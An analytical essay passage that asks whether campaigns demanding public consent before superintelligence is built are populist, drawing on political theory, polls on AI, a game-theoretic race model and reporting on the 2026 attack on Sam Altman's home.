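Fortunato and the Common Dreams commentary both identify a powerful minority, but they explain its behavior by its situation. The claim that profit drives a company's decisions applies to nearly every company. Fortunato writes that the political economy of AI is about "who gets to decide" as well as who gets richer, and accuses no one of corruption. Fortunato also criticizes populism along with concentrated private power. The article argues that populist leaders and large technology firms both see regulators and independent courts as obstacles, for different reasons, and that a populist campaign to weaken those institutions would leave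 the firms freer.

Émile Torres's essay for Truthdig is more heated. The word "tyrannical" in its title sounds like a judgment of someone's character, though in the republican tradition a tyrant is above all a ruler whom nobody can hold to account. Torres also accuses the companies of insincerity, saying they act unilaterally despite "making noises about respecting democracy", though this is fairly mild by the standards of political writing.

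Elsewhere Torres goes much further. The socialist magazine Jacobin (2025) presents Torres's argument that many Silicon Valley leaders look forward to a future in which superintelligent digital beings replace biological humans. This argument concerns the leaders' motives as well as their power. It is not a charge of ordinary corruption, because people who sincerely hold such a view may be indifferent to money. But Mudde and Rovira Kaltwasser use "corrupt" broadly, for an elite that works against the people, and leaders who hoped to see humanity replaced would fit. Torres's demand for consent is therefore about power, but the broader argument about motives is moral condemnation in Mudde's sense.

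Senator Bernie Sanders is harder to classify. Taken literally, his phrase "Big Tech oligarchs" means only that a few people rule, but most listeners will hear an insult. He has also denounced the greed of the very rich for decades. Greed is a moral failing, so those denunciations meet the condition about a corrupt elite.

The senator's case against superintelligence, however, does not depend on executives being greedy. In April 2026, Sanders held a symposium on the existential threat of AI. According to another commentary on Common Dreams, he described the threats to jobs, lonely young people's reliance on chatbots, mass surveillance and the spread of falsehoods, and then named a greater danger, that "the human race could lose control over this technology". That could happen even if the executives meant well. Sun notes in *AI populism's warning shots* that one of Sanders's most widely shared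 videos on AI consists largely of clips of the executives. The clips may make them look bad, but they also let viewers hear and judge what the executives predicted.

Jim Hightower's column is the most moralized of these texts. He starts from the shared argument, asking whether any of the "tech barons" have asked readers if they want to go where AI is taking them, and says that nobody has consulted him. He describes the billionaires whom "We The People" never elected as "egomaniacal, anti-social, profiteering", and names Musk, Bezos, Zuckerberg, Altman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He ends by warning of "kakistocracy", which he defines as "Government by the very worst people in society".

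This goes well past the line Mudde draws. It also changes the argument, though Hightower probably didn't notice. Replacing these billionaires with better people would help a great deal if the trouble is that they are the worst people in society, but not if the trouble is that nobody elected them. Some of the column's other complaints are about conduct, such as the conditions in Amazon's warehouses and the industry's lobbying against public interference. Readers can check these complaints, which would count against the companies even if the people in charge were no worse than anyone else.

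### Blaming a race or blaming people

Some opponents of superintelligence tend to blame the race more than the companies in it. Two opinion pieces in local American outlets, Santomauro's *A Reckless Race to Superintelligence Is a Race Everyone Loses* (2026) and the Bangor Daily News's *Nobody wins the race to superintelligence* (2026), describe a race without winners. The Bangor piece appeals to "every political and corporate leader" to absorb this point. People don't usually appeal in this way to opponents they think can't be persuaded.

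Game theorists would call this a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two AI companies must each choose whether to race or hold back. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for company A and then for company B.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both companies race and each gets 1, although each would have gotten 3 if both had held back.

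Better people at the top would not necessarily change this, because a conscientious executive might race to keep a careless rival from getting there first. An agreement that binds both companies would help, and on this view the executives could be parties to it. Altman described the industry in a similar way in the blog post that The Decoder summarizes. He wrote of a "ring of power" dynamic, in which people who have glimpsed artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level AI, cannot stop trying to control it. He proposed sharing the technology widely so that nobody has the ring.

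This can excuse the companies too easily. Their founders chose to enter the race, and a company that lobbies against rules that would bind every competitor helps keep the race going. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) criticizes technology "prophets" who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. If leaders who could support a binding agreement tell everyone that no agreement is possible, they deserve some blame for the result. But people can blame them for particular decisions, as they would blame a negligent employer, without treating them as an evil class.

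Bloomberg Opinion columnist Adrian Wooldridge suggests that technology leaders have become targets of public anger partly because they warn of terrible consequences and then go ahead anyway. To an outsider this looks like hypocrisy or worse. The dilemma above offers a less sinister explanation, since someone can sincerely fear a race and still have a reason to join it. That may or may not explain a particular executive's behavior.

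### Whether high stakes rule out compromise

When politics becomes moralized, people treat compromise as betrayal. Campaigners who fear extinction might seem especially prone to this, because there is no obvious midpoint between survival and extinction. A ban that covered only half the world might achieve very little if one careless project anywhere would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

But someone who rejects a half-measure for this reason is making a claim about what would work, and new evidence could change their mind. In moralized politics, people consider a deal wrong because of who is on the other side. Both attitudes can lead to the same refusal, so the reasons people give are a better guide to which attitude they hold than how often they refuse.

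High stakes can also be a reason to accept half-measures. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of extinction is 10% and a weak law would lower it to 9%. Among about eight billion people, that one-point reduction would save 80 million lives on average, so anybody who believed those figures should want the law immediately. The best reason to oppose it would be tactical, since legislators might pass it, feel they had done their part, and never return to the subject.

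Prominent campaigners have accepted partial measures. On 3 October 2025, less than three weeks before it released the Statement, the Future of Life Institute celebrated new AI safety legislation as a landmark, although it fell far short of a prohibition. Sanders's proposed moratorium on data centers would delay AI without settling whether anyone may ever build superintelligence. The permanent ban in the Sanders and Casar bill leaves much less room for compromise, but its sponsors have put it to a legislature, where other members can amend it or vote it down.

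Someone can even condemn an elite morally and still want to bargain with it. Precariat Musings morally condemns elites, blaming public hostility to AI on half a century of "short-sighted elite greed and hubris". Yet it also describes elites as inevitable and proposes a settlement in which they would keep many of their advantages in return for accepting shorter working weeks, windfall taxes on AI profits and some public ownership of AI companies. The essay is about the distribution of AI's benefits rather than superintelligence, where the stakes are higher and a compromise is harder to imagine. Still, it shows why a reader should check separately for moral condemnation of an elite and a refusal to compromise with it.

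Some safety advocates worry that arguments about the high stakes of AI could radicalize people who are not campaigners. Agustín Covarrubias co-directs Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on the risks of advanced AI. Three days after someone threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's house, he said that listeners can misread such arguments as a justification for extreme action, so preventing radicalization has to be a constant effort (*Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*, a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

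### The attacks on Altman's home

At about 3:45 a.m. on 10 April 2026, a Molotov cocktail set fire to a gate at the San Francisco house but hurt nobody. Within hours, police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas at OpenAI's headquarters. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), he had struck the building's glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn it down and kill anyone inside.

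Two days later, shots fired from a vehicle hit the house. Police arrested a man and a woman, but ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home struck by gunfire* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether they had targeted the house deliberately. Sun discussed both incidents in the essay on AI populism while admitting that the motives were unknown. Without a known motive, the gunfire is not evidence about opposition to AI.

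The man from Texas pleaded not guilty in state court on 5 May to attempted murder and attempted arson (Associated Press, 2026). He also faces federal charges. In June, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to request a late checkout, because they thought she might have helped him. The case was back in court on 8 July. According to *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026), his lawyer said that he had acute psychosis at the time of the attack and was now receiving treatment. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, when prosecutors must show that they have enough evidence for a trial.

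The best-documented of his alleged writings is "Your Last Warning", which police say they found on him. Prosecutors say it called for the killing of AI executives and investors, listed names and addresses, and referred to humanity's "impending extinction". There is also a Substack account in his name, though the FBI said in April that it still had work to do on that material. In one post, quoted by The Decoder, the writer says humanity is building a dangerous technology because "a few insecure men at the top decided so". Apart from the word "insecure", this is the campaigns' own premise about who is making the decision. In another passage, quoted by Sun, the writer calls AI executives "sociopaths/psychopaths" and tells readers that they are "almost nothing like you". Here the writer has moved from criticizing the executives' power to criticizing their nature, as Hightower later did.

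Anthony Aguirre, who heads the safety organization Future of Life Institute, called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" the same day, in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). Goldman reported in *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) that two protest groups, PauseAI and Stop AI, also condemned the violence and said the suspect had never been a member. He had, however, spent time in their online forums. PauseAI says in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that he posted 34 messages on its public Discord server in about two years, and that moderators warned him about one of them. The group says he had no role in it and attended none of its events.

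Some critics held the movement partly responsible. Krishnan, the White House adviser who had dismissed the Statement, told "the doomers" to look at what they had "helped incite". According to the NonZero Newsletter, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter against AI alarmism, read the suspect's Discord posts and found "a long radicalization process" shaped by rhetoric about existential risk. This criticism deserves a serious answer, because the suspect did write about extinction and spend time among people who discuss it, and some of their ideas very likely reached him.

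But the attack has many other possible causes. The suspect's lawyer points to psychosis. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* reports that Altman first connected the attack with a critical New Yorker profile of him, which he called "incendiary". He later said he regretted the word. *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*, a CNN report by Duffy, describes an online exchange in which the suspect discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of killing the head of a health insurance company, a crime unrelated to AI. Platformer notes that Altman and other AI executives have themselves spoken of AI as a threat to human existence for a decade.

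Even if the campaigns' rhetoric did influence him, one person's words are weak evidence about a movement. A cause with a very large audience will probably reach some violent or unwell people whatever its message is. Suppose that the chance of at least one attack is 60% for a large movement with a peaceful message and 90% for one whose message encourages violence. An attack is then only one and a half times as likely under the violent message, so it should shift a reader's opinion a little and no more. (The percentages are made up, but the reasoning holds for any two numbers that are fairly close together.)

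Shared vocabulary adds little, because "gambling" is a common metaphor for taking risks at other people's expense, and people use it of bankers too. The suspect wrote that AI executives were "gambling with your future". In the political commentary *The Manufactured End*, Moodie (2026) also says that executives are gambling with people's lives. Moodie is reporting the message of a former Anthropic employee who had resigned and gone on television, and Moodie asks readers for collective intervention.

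A pattern of attacks would be better evidence, and there are some signs of one, but mostly in a separate dispute over data centers, whose neighbors mostly complain about electricity bills and noise. Days before the firebombing, someone fired 13 rounds into the home of an Indianapolis city councilman who had backed a data center, and left a note reading "No data centers". The Philadelphia Inquirer cites Princeton researchers who counted at least six cases in a year of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policy or data centers. Wooldridge expects more violence, but from people who have lost income and control over their lives. He compares them with the Luddites, English workers who smashed more than a thousand machines between 1811 and 1817. Some people online did cheer the attack on Altman's home, which is disturbing, but their reaction is evidence about the public mood that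 Sun described, not about the groups that drafted the demand for consent.

For those groups, it makes more sense to look at what their leaders say and whom they exclude. Stop AI says that the suspect asked on its forum whether talking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told it would. Duffy also reports that the group had removed its co-founders after they made "provocative statements regarding violence" the year before. Those statements are more troubling than anything the suspect posted, because founders, unlike a stranger on its forum, speak for an organization. But the group removed them before the attack, when there was no news coverage of it to respond to.

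## Whether the campaigns assume a single people

Jim Hightower's column condemns an elite very harshly, but condemning an elite is only one part of the ideational definition of populism. Whether the campaigners also assume a unitary people depends partly on whom they mean by "the people", and they mean several different groups.

### Who the people are

Hightower's "We The People" means Americans, because he takes the phrase from the Constitution. Casar's "AI populists" would stand with working people, a group that excludes the rich. Sanders wants the people of America and the world to decide.

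The press release for the *Statement on Superintelligence* shifts from Americans to humanity without comment. In it, Hardin quotes Tegmark saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". Anthony Aguirre says that AI developers have not "been asking humanity if this is OK", and adds, "We did – and they think it's unacceptable." Both men were describing the same survey of 2,000 US adults.

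Greg Colbourn, commenting on a copy of the Future of Life Institute Statement on the Effective Altruism Forum, took the same step more openly. After listing the American results, he wrote "I imagine global public opinion is similar" and urged readers to mobilize that majority. But opinion in other countries may differ. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 reported an Ipsos survey in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products. That question was about ordinary products, and the Chinese respondents might still oppose superintelligence, but a survey of Americans can't show what humanity thinks.

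### Whether humanity can be a populist people

Humanity seems a poor fit for "the people" in the populist sense because it excludes almost nobody. Nationalists can contrast the nation with foreigners, but a campaign that speaks for humanity can't treat AI executives as outsiders in the same way, because they are human too.

Research on the Democracy in Europe Movement 2025 (DiEM25) suggests that this answer is too hasty. Yanis Varoufakis, a former Greek finance minister, launched DiEM25 in 2016 to "democratise Europe" across national borders. *The Democracy in Europe Movement (DiEM25) and the limitations of transnational populism* (Moffitt, De Cleen and colleagues, 2019) examines the movement's manifestos, speeches, press releases and interviews. The researchers distinguish nationalism, which contrasts members of a nation with outsiders, from populism, which contrasts the people, as the underdog,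 with an elite that has power over them. They classed DiEM25 as transnational populism because it set a European people against an elite while welcoming refugees.

By this reasoning, a populist people must be contrasted with somebody above it, but not necessarily with foreigners. "Humanity" could be such a people if the word meant everyone except a powerful few, so it matters what a text contrasts humanity with. Several of the signatories Hardin quotes contrast it with machines. Jon Wolfsthal, a former National Security Council official, calls advanced AI "a common challenge for all of humanity" and objects to presenting the debate as a struggle between doomers and optimists. In that sentence, AI developers are part of humanity and face the same danger as everyone else.

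Aguirre and Sanders do set humanity or the people against the companies, which brings their sentences closer to populism as Moffitt and colleagues describe it. But that description concerns only who is above and who is below, so a text can fit it without suggesting that the people are pure or agree with one another.

DiEM25 also had trouble turning its transnational people into a political force. Its leaders switched between "the people" of Europe and the separate "peoples" of its nations, and none of its national branches won a seat in the 2019 European elections. Moffitt and colleagues think that similar movements will meet the same obstacle, because people still hold and defend most of their rights as citizens of a particular state (full study in De Cleen, Moffitt and colleagues, 2020, *The Potentials and Difficulties of Transnational Populism*). The consent campaigns have a similar problem.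 They appeal to humanity, but the bill is before the US Congress and the poll surveyed Americans.

A campaigner could also make humanity exclusive by describing the people who build AI as outside it or against it. There are hints of this. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute promoted a set of principles for an "emerging pro-human movement", a name that suggests the movement's opponents are against humans. *Artificial Debates* predicts demand for a populist who would "give America back to humanity", which implies that somebody other than humans has taken it. Torres argues more specifically that many Silicon Valley leaders look forward to digital successors. If this is true of a particular executive, that person does want something most people would consider hostile to humanity.

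Still, accusing people of acting against a group is different from saying they don't belong to it. A citizen who says that the government is betraying the country doesn't usually mean that ministers should lose their right to vote. "Pro-human" is much like "pro-life" and "pro-choice", labels that make one side of a dispute sound good without denying the other side's right to take part. To meet Müller's test, a campaigner would have to say that AI builders aren't part of the people and that their opinions therefore don't count. Neither the Statement nor the press release contains anything like that. The man accused of firebombing Altman's house, who allegedly wrote that AI executives are "almost nothing like you", came much closer to saying it, but he wasn't writing for a campaign.

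### The poll that came with the Statement

Most of the campaigners' claims about what the public wants go back to one survey, reported in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The public affairs and communications firm surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, reaching them by text message and through a panel. It weighted the answers to match the national population and put the margin of error at 2.2 percentage points.

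The survey defined "superhuman AI" for respondents as AI that would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", which is close to the definition in the Statement. Respondents also read that companies including Meta and OpenAI intended to build such systems, that proponents expected enormous benefits and that critics warned of extreme risks. They read too that the step from expert-level to superhuman AI might take only months or weeks, which may have alarmed some of them.

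The answers on how developers should proceed were:

| View of superhuman AI | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Nobody should ever develop it | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming that it is safe and controllable | 34% |
| Ambiguous | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes | 11% |
| Develop it as quickly as possible | 5% |
| Other or no answer | 4% |

The 34%, 11% and 4% come from subtraction. Bryson Gillette adds the top two rows to get the 64% who are "not bought in", and counts the 11% and the 5% as "bought in".

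Hardin describes the 64% as people who think that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. But the 64% includes the 30% who said never, and they are not waiting for scientists to agree. The Statement's conditional prohibition fits the views of the other 34% and might satisfy many of the 30% for now, while the permanent ban in the Sanders and Casar bill fits only the views of the 30%.

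A bigger problem with the 5% figure is that it covers only people who wanted companies to develop the technology "as quickly as possible", according to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The institute treats this answer as support for the status quo, but someone content with the status quo could just as well have chosen normal business processes. Adding those people brings the total to 16%. Tegmark's claim about 95% of Americans counts everyone who didn't choose the fastest option, including people who were happy with normal business processes and people who had no opinion. He could have said, without exaggerating, that a large majority of Americans (64%) opposed building superintelligence under current conditions.

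The survey also asked about safety rather than consent. It is good evidence that the United States lacked strong public buy-in in the autumn of 2025, but it doesn't show that Americans think such buy-in should be required. When Bryson Gillette asked who should determine whether and how to develop superhuman AI, the most popular answers were international scientific organizations, national regulators and independent scientific organizations, with technology companies fourth.

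The respondents did not look like a people with one mind either. Asked to rate reasons for and against developing superhuman AI, 67% said that solving major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop it, and 66% said that possible human extinction was a good reason not to. These shares add up to 133%, so at least 33% of respondents must have accepted both. Another 23% called possible extinction a *bad* reason not to develop it. Some of them may have meant this, but others probably misread the question because of its awkward negative.

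### What other polls found

Bryson Gillette polled on the subject again in September 2026. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% of 1,000 registered voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, and that 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The 58% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 64%, because the firm asked a different group a different question.

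Most other pollsters ask about AI in general, usually about its speed:

- Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 adults for the Pew Research Center in February. They found that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right, 2% thought it was too slow and 16% weren't sure.
- The Associated Press reporters Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, describe an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September. In that poll, 64% said too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow.

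These organizations have no stake in the Statement, and their results make it unlikely that Bryson Gillette's question wording created the appearance of public unease. But someone can think AI is moving too fast without wanting to prohibit anything. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 30% of Americans wanted US companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Neither result contradicts the 64%, since a person might want slower progress on AI in general and none on superintelligence. But both suggest that fewer people support stopping when they can choose a milder option.

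In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, which favors AI regulation, tested several descriptions of government oversight on 1,007 likely voters. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports that support ranged from 59% to 78% depending on the wording. In its fuller report, the institute (2026) says that most voters preferred safety measures to either an outright ban or no rules. The institute had little reason to play down support for tough measures, so the preference for something short of a ban is more believable than if an industry lobby had reported it.

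The differences between groups are mostly differences of degree:

- **Party:** Democrats worry more about speed than Republicans do, but the gap varies. The share who said AI was advancing too quickly was 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans in a poll by YouGov (2026) that ended on 1 June. It was 68% and 56% in July, in YouGov's *Plus polling on AI, military spending, nuclear energy, and nuclear weapons*, and about three-quarters and half in the AP-NORC poll. The parties may be drawing apart, although the last figures come from a different pollster.
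- **Sex:** women are more worried than men. The figures from the Pew Research Center (2026) are 68% and 58%. In a European survey that Social Europe describes, men were more positive about AI than women in every country.
- **Age:** the results conflict. Pew found almost no difference, with 61% to 65% of every age group saying too quickly. In the AP-NORC poll people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60, but YouGov found that adults under 45 were more likely than older ones to call the pace about right.
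- **Country:** in Britain, NatCen found equally high support for AI regulation among people with left-wing and right-wing views. None of these polls says much about Africa, Asia or Latin America, where most of humanity lives.

Americans also disagree about who should be in charge of AI. Balara (2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters wanted a careful approach to AI, but there was little agreement about who should regulate it. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, describes a study in which North Americans' beliefs about AI's economic effects tended to follow existing political divisions. A campaigner would be roughly right to say that the people want caution, but wrong to say that they have the same values or want the same institutions.

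### Majorities and exclusive claims

Campaigners can make three similar-sounding claims about the public: that most people agree with them, that all real people agree with them, and that only they speak for the people. The first is a claim about numbers and is not populist, even when exaggerated. The second implies a unitary people, because anyone who disagrees no longer counts as one of the real people. The third meets Müller's test for populism.

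The press release contains many claims about majorities, including two that readers can check against a poll. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complains about chatbots that "groom our kids" and produce slop and advertisements, and says that "most people don't want that". Aguirre says the companies' path is "wildly out of step with what the public wants".

Two statements in the release come closest to a claim that all real people agree: the headline, that a poll shows Americans "Don't Want It", and Aguirre's remark that humanity finds the companies' plans unacceptable. Both leave out the minority. But CBS News wrote in a headline that "Americans" want to slow AI down, and nobody would take that to mean every American. The release also prints the 64% figure, so readers can see that about a third of respondents did not side with the institute. Aguirre exaggerates how many people agree with him,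 but he doesn't say that the rest are less human, whereas Nigel Farage's phrase about "real people" gave the losing 48% a lower status.

His "We did" could suggest that the institute alone speaks for the public. It is a little unfair to the companies, since Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans in 2023 what principles its chatbot should follow, though not whether it should build superintelligence. But in its summary of the poll, the institute encourages independent researchers to run similar studies. It would have no reason to invite others to check what the people think if it believed that it alone truly spoke for them.

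The evidence against assuming a single people is stronger for the Statement and its press release than for the whole movement. When Sanders contrasts the people with a handful of oligarchs, he is saying who should decide, not that the people will all decide the same way. Hightower's position is less clear. He writes that "We The People" never elected the billionaires, which is also true of people who disagree with him, but he writes as if his readers shared his opinion of the billionaires. This could reasonably be read as a hint of a single people, though a columnist addressing his own subscribers can expect a good deal of agreement.

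### The mixed list of signatories

Supporters of the Statement often cite its signatories as proof that it isn't factional. The signatories include both Susan Rice and Steve Bannon, which makes it hard to argue that the Statement treats only one party or class as the people. Bannon is widely regarded as a populist, but his signature doesn't change the Statement's meaning.

One objection is that the list hides disagreement about more than the signatories' reasons for signing. Yoshua Bengio talks about how "to safely advance toward superintelligence", so he can imagine the prohibition ending. The actor Stephen Fry says that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control. If he is right, scientists could never honestly agree that it can be controlled, and the prohibition would last forever. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore calls creating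 superintelligent machines immoral as well as dangerous, and better engineering wouldn't necessarily answer a moral objection. All three agree about what should happen now, but they might oppose each other bitterly if a safe design appeared.

People in a democracy often agree on a particular rule while disagreeing about the theory behind it, which the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an "incompletely theorized agreement." A Catholic and a libertarian, for example, can both vote against a surveillance law for different reasons. The institute printed the conflicting explanations side by side in its own press release, which would be odd if it wanted to present the people as having one set of values.

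The list is weaker evidence of pluralism than it looks, though, because pluralism is mainly about how people treat those who disagree with them, and everyone on the list agrees with the demand. Populist movements can also unite very different people against a common opponent, and a campaigner could use the variety of names to suggest that no decent person disagrees. Wolfsthal's refusal to divide the debate into doomers and optimists is only one sentence, but it is stronger evidence of pluralism than the number of parties represented, because it concerns the people who didn't sign.

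### Populist attitudes and support for restrictions

Another way to connect the campaigns with populism would be to study their supporters. If people with populist attitudes were much more likely than others to want limits on superintelligence, the demand might appeal to populists even if its wording was not populist. No published survey appears to have measured both populist attitudes and support for such limits in the same people.

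The nearest studies address different questions. König, in the European Journal of Political Research, found that populists appear to oppose the use of AI in political decision-making. That fits the belief that politicians should carry out the people's will, but people who hold this belief might not object to a company building a very capable AI for medicine. In a master's thesis, Manschein (2023) ran an experiment with 752 people, of whom 199 chatted with ChatGPT, 226 watched a video about it and 327 did neither. Populist attitudes rose on some measures after exposure to AI. The experiment tested whether AI makes people more populist, and it is weak evidence because it is a single study with mixed results.

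Evidence from Britain is closer to the campaigns' language. *UK Compass*, a report on voters' views of technology policy, tested several arguments for AI regulation. Reining in the power of tech billionaires was the only one that appealed to supporters of both the left-wing Greens and the right-wing populist Reform UK. Most Reform voters preferred it to a pro-business argument. But people vote for a populist party for many reasons, including immigration and taxes, and Green voters liked the argument too.

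Anyone who runs the missing survey should not average the parts of populism, for the reason Wuttke and colleagues gave. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and that distrust alone could produce a strong link between average populism scores and support for restrictions.

The size of the majority also limits what such a survey could show. Suppose, with an invented figure, that 20% of American adults hold every part of the populist outlook, and that all of them are among the 64% who do not support superhuman AI. More than two-thirds of that group, or 44% of adults, would still not be populists.

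## Public consent compared with the general will

A public that disagrees about almost everything can still give or refuse permission. Hospital patients have different illnesses and values, but any of them can refuse an operation without explaining why, let a relative decide for them, or change their minds before surgery. By contrast, a general will, if the people have one, exists before anyone asks them, and politicians only have to find it and carry it out. The demand for public consent is populist in the ideational sense only if it relies on such a will.

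### Locke and Rousseau

The best-known theory of political consent comes from the English philosopher John Locke. In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he argued that people are naturally free and equal, so nobody can come under another person's political power without agreeing to it. Each person first agrees to form a community, and the majority then decides. The majority can act through elected representatives, who hold their power on trust. If the representatives betray that trust, the people may take the power back.

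Public consent is the consent of a majority, not of each person. If 70% of a country approved of building superintelligence, the other 30% would face the same risks without having agreed to them. Requiring everyone's agreement would avoid this, but it would give every person on Earth a veto. Campaigners who ask for broad support rather than unanimity therefore rely on Locke's idea that members of a community should accept what most of them decide. That idea is plausible for Americans and the laws of Congress, but less so for humanity, which has never formed such a community.

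Locke also believed in tacit consent, and thought that someone who merely travels on a country's roads has agreed to obey its government while there. A defender of the AI companies could similarly argue that people have consented to superintelligence by using chatbots, or by electing a Congress that has not banned it. The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the standard reply to Locke in 1748. He argued that a man carried aboard a ship while asleep does not accept the captain's authority by staying, because his only alternative is to jump into the sea. Likewise, people would not escape the effects of superintelligence by giving up chatbots or moving to another country.

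Rousseau treated a vote more like an answer to a factual question. In *The Social Contract* (1762), he wrote that citizens voting on a law are judging whether it agrees with the general will, and that those who lose the vote learn they were mistaken. He also denied that anyone could represent this will, and said that the English were free only while they were electing members of Parliament. After a vote about superintelligence, Rousseau would say that the losing side had been wrong, while Locke would say only that it had been outvoted. Rousseau's view is much closer to how populists treat dissent.

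But Rousseau was more cautious than most populists. He thought that the people are often deceived, and that the more serious a question is, the closer the winning side should come to unanimity. This second point is a good defense of the word "strong" in the *Statement on Superintelligence*, and people can accept it without believing in a general will. Bare majorities are tolerable for most decisions because voters can correct a mistake later, but nobody could withdraw their consent if a superintelligence escaped human control.

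A downside of a high bar is that it lets a minority block something most people want, and some people might die of diseases that a superintelligence would have cured. How high the bar should be depends largely on how likely a disaster is, which a vote can't determine.

### Who would have to agree

A vote cannot settle who is entitled to vote, because somebody must first decide who takes part in it. The political philosopher Robert Goodin started from this puzzle in a 2007 article, "Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives". He concluded that the all-affected principle, which Nozick had challenged with the example of the four suitors, would give a say to more people than its supporters usually notice.

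Suppose a country is considering a dam that would dry up a river in a neighboring country. The neighbors will be affected only if the country builds the dam, but the electorate has to be chosen before the vote. So it has to include everyone whom any of the available options might affect, and for many decisions that could be nearly everybody in the world. Goodin took this conclusion seriously as a matter of principle. Because a worldwide electorate is impractical, he also discussed substitutes, such as limiting what a country may do to outsiders or making it compensate them.

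The conclusion sounds absurd for a dam, but much less so for superintelligence, which people on both sides expect to affect everyone. Compensation is also a poor substitute when the possible harm is extinction. Goodin's argument therefore gives the campaigns a reason to appeal to humanity, even though their polls and bills are national. But it doesn't show that humanity has a single will, and eight billion voters would probably agree on less than American voters do.

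"Sovereignty" can also mean the independence of a state rather than the authority of its people. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes a British lawmaker who wants to ban superintelligence and told colleagues that "we need to take back control" if the UK is to be "truly sovereign". The lawmaker was warning of a danger to the country from machines "under no one's command", and didn't set the British people against an elite. The phrase "take back control" may still sound populist, because it was the slogan of the campaign to leave the European Union. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for such bans, says it is also working with legislators in other countries. That would give the publics of several countries a say through their own parliaments, which is about as close to Goodin's worldwide electorate as a campaign can get at present.

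### Riker's argument against a popular will

In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), the American political scientist William Riker used "populist" in his own sense, to mean someone who treats the result of a vote as the will of the people and thinks governments should enact it for that reason. A liberal, in Riker's sense, expects much less from voting and values it because it lets citizens remove officials. Riker's populists don't need to believe in a corrupt elite or a pure people, so a supporter of referendums could be a populist by his definition but not by Mudde's.

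Riker thought that populism in this sense was incoherent, and his main reason was mathematical. Suppose that 100 voters rank three policies on superintelligence as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | Build now | Regulate | Prohibit |
| 33 | Regulate | Prohibit | Build now |
| 32 | Prohibit | Build now | Regulate |

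Comparing the policies two at a time gives these majorities:

- Build now beats regulate by 67 to 33 (35 + 32 against 33).
- Regulate beats prohibit by 68 to 32 (35 + 33 against 32).
- Prohibit beats build now by 65 to 35 (33 + 32 against 35).

Each voter has a consistent ranking, but the majority preferences form a cycle. Whichever policy the government chose, at least 65 of the 100 voters would have agreed on a different policy they preferred. An accelerationist could truthfully say that two-thirds of voters would rather build now than regulate, and a campaigner could truthfully say that almost two-thirds would rather prohibit than build now.

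The order of voting then decides the result. Suppose voters first choose between two policies, and the winner then faces the third. If they start with build now against regulate, build now wins and then loses to prohibit. If they start with regulate against prohibit, regulate wins and then loses to build now. Whichever policy the chair holds back until the end will win, so the chair can pick the outcome. Riker argued that an outside observer can't be sure whether a result reflects what voters wanted or how the vote was arranged, so it is meaningless to call it the will of the people.

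This is a serious problem for anyone who says the people want prohibition, because that claim depends on what the alternative is. It is less of a problem for someone who says only that the public must agree before companies build superintelligence. That is a yes-or-no question, and majority preferences can't form a cycle when there are only two options.

But reducing the choice to two options is a kind of agenda-setting. The signatories of the Statement start from prohibition and ask whether the public wants to lift it. Most companies would prefer to start from freedom to build and ask whether the public wants to stop them. For the voters in the table, the result is the same for both questions, since 65 prefer prohibition either way. But if a strong majority means two-thirds, neither side has one, and the starting rule stays in force. The campaigners therefore need a separate argument for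 starting from prohibition, and their best one is that a country can end a prohibition later but may not be able to undo a superintelligence.

### How realistic the cycle is

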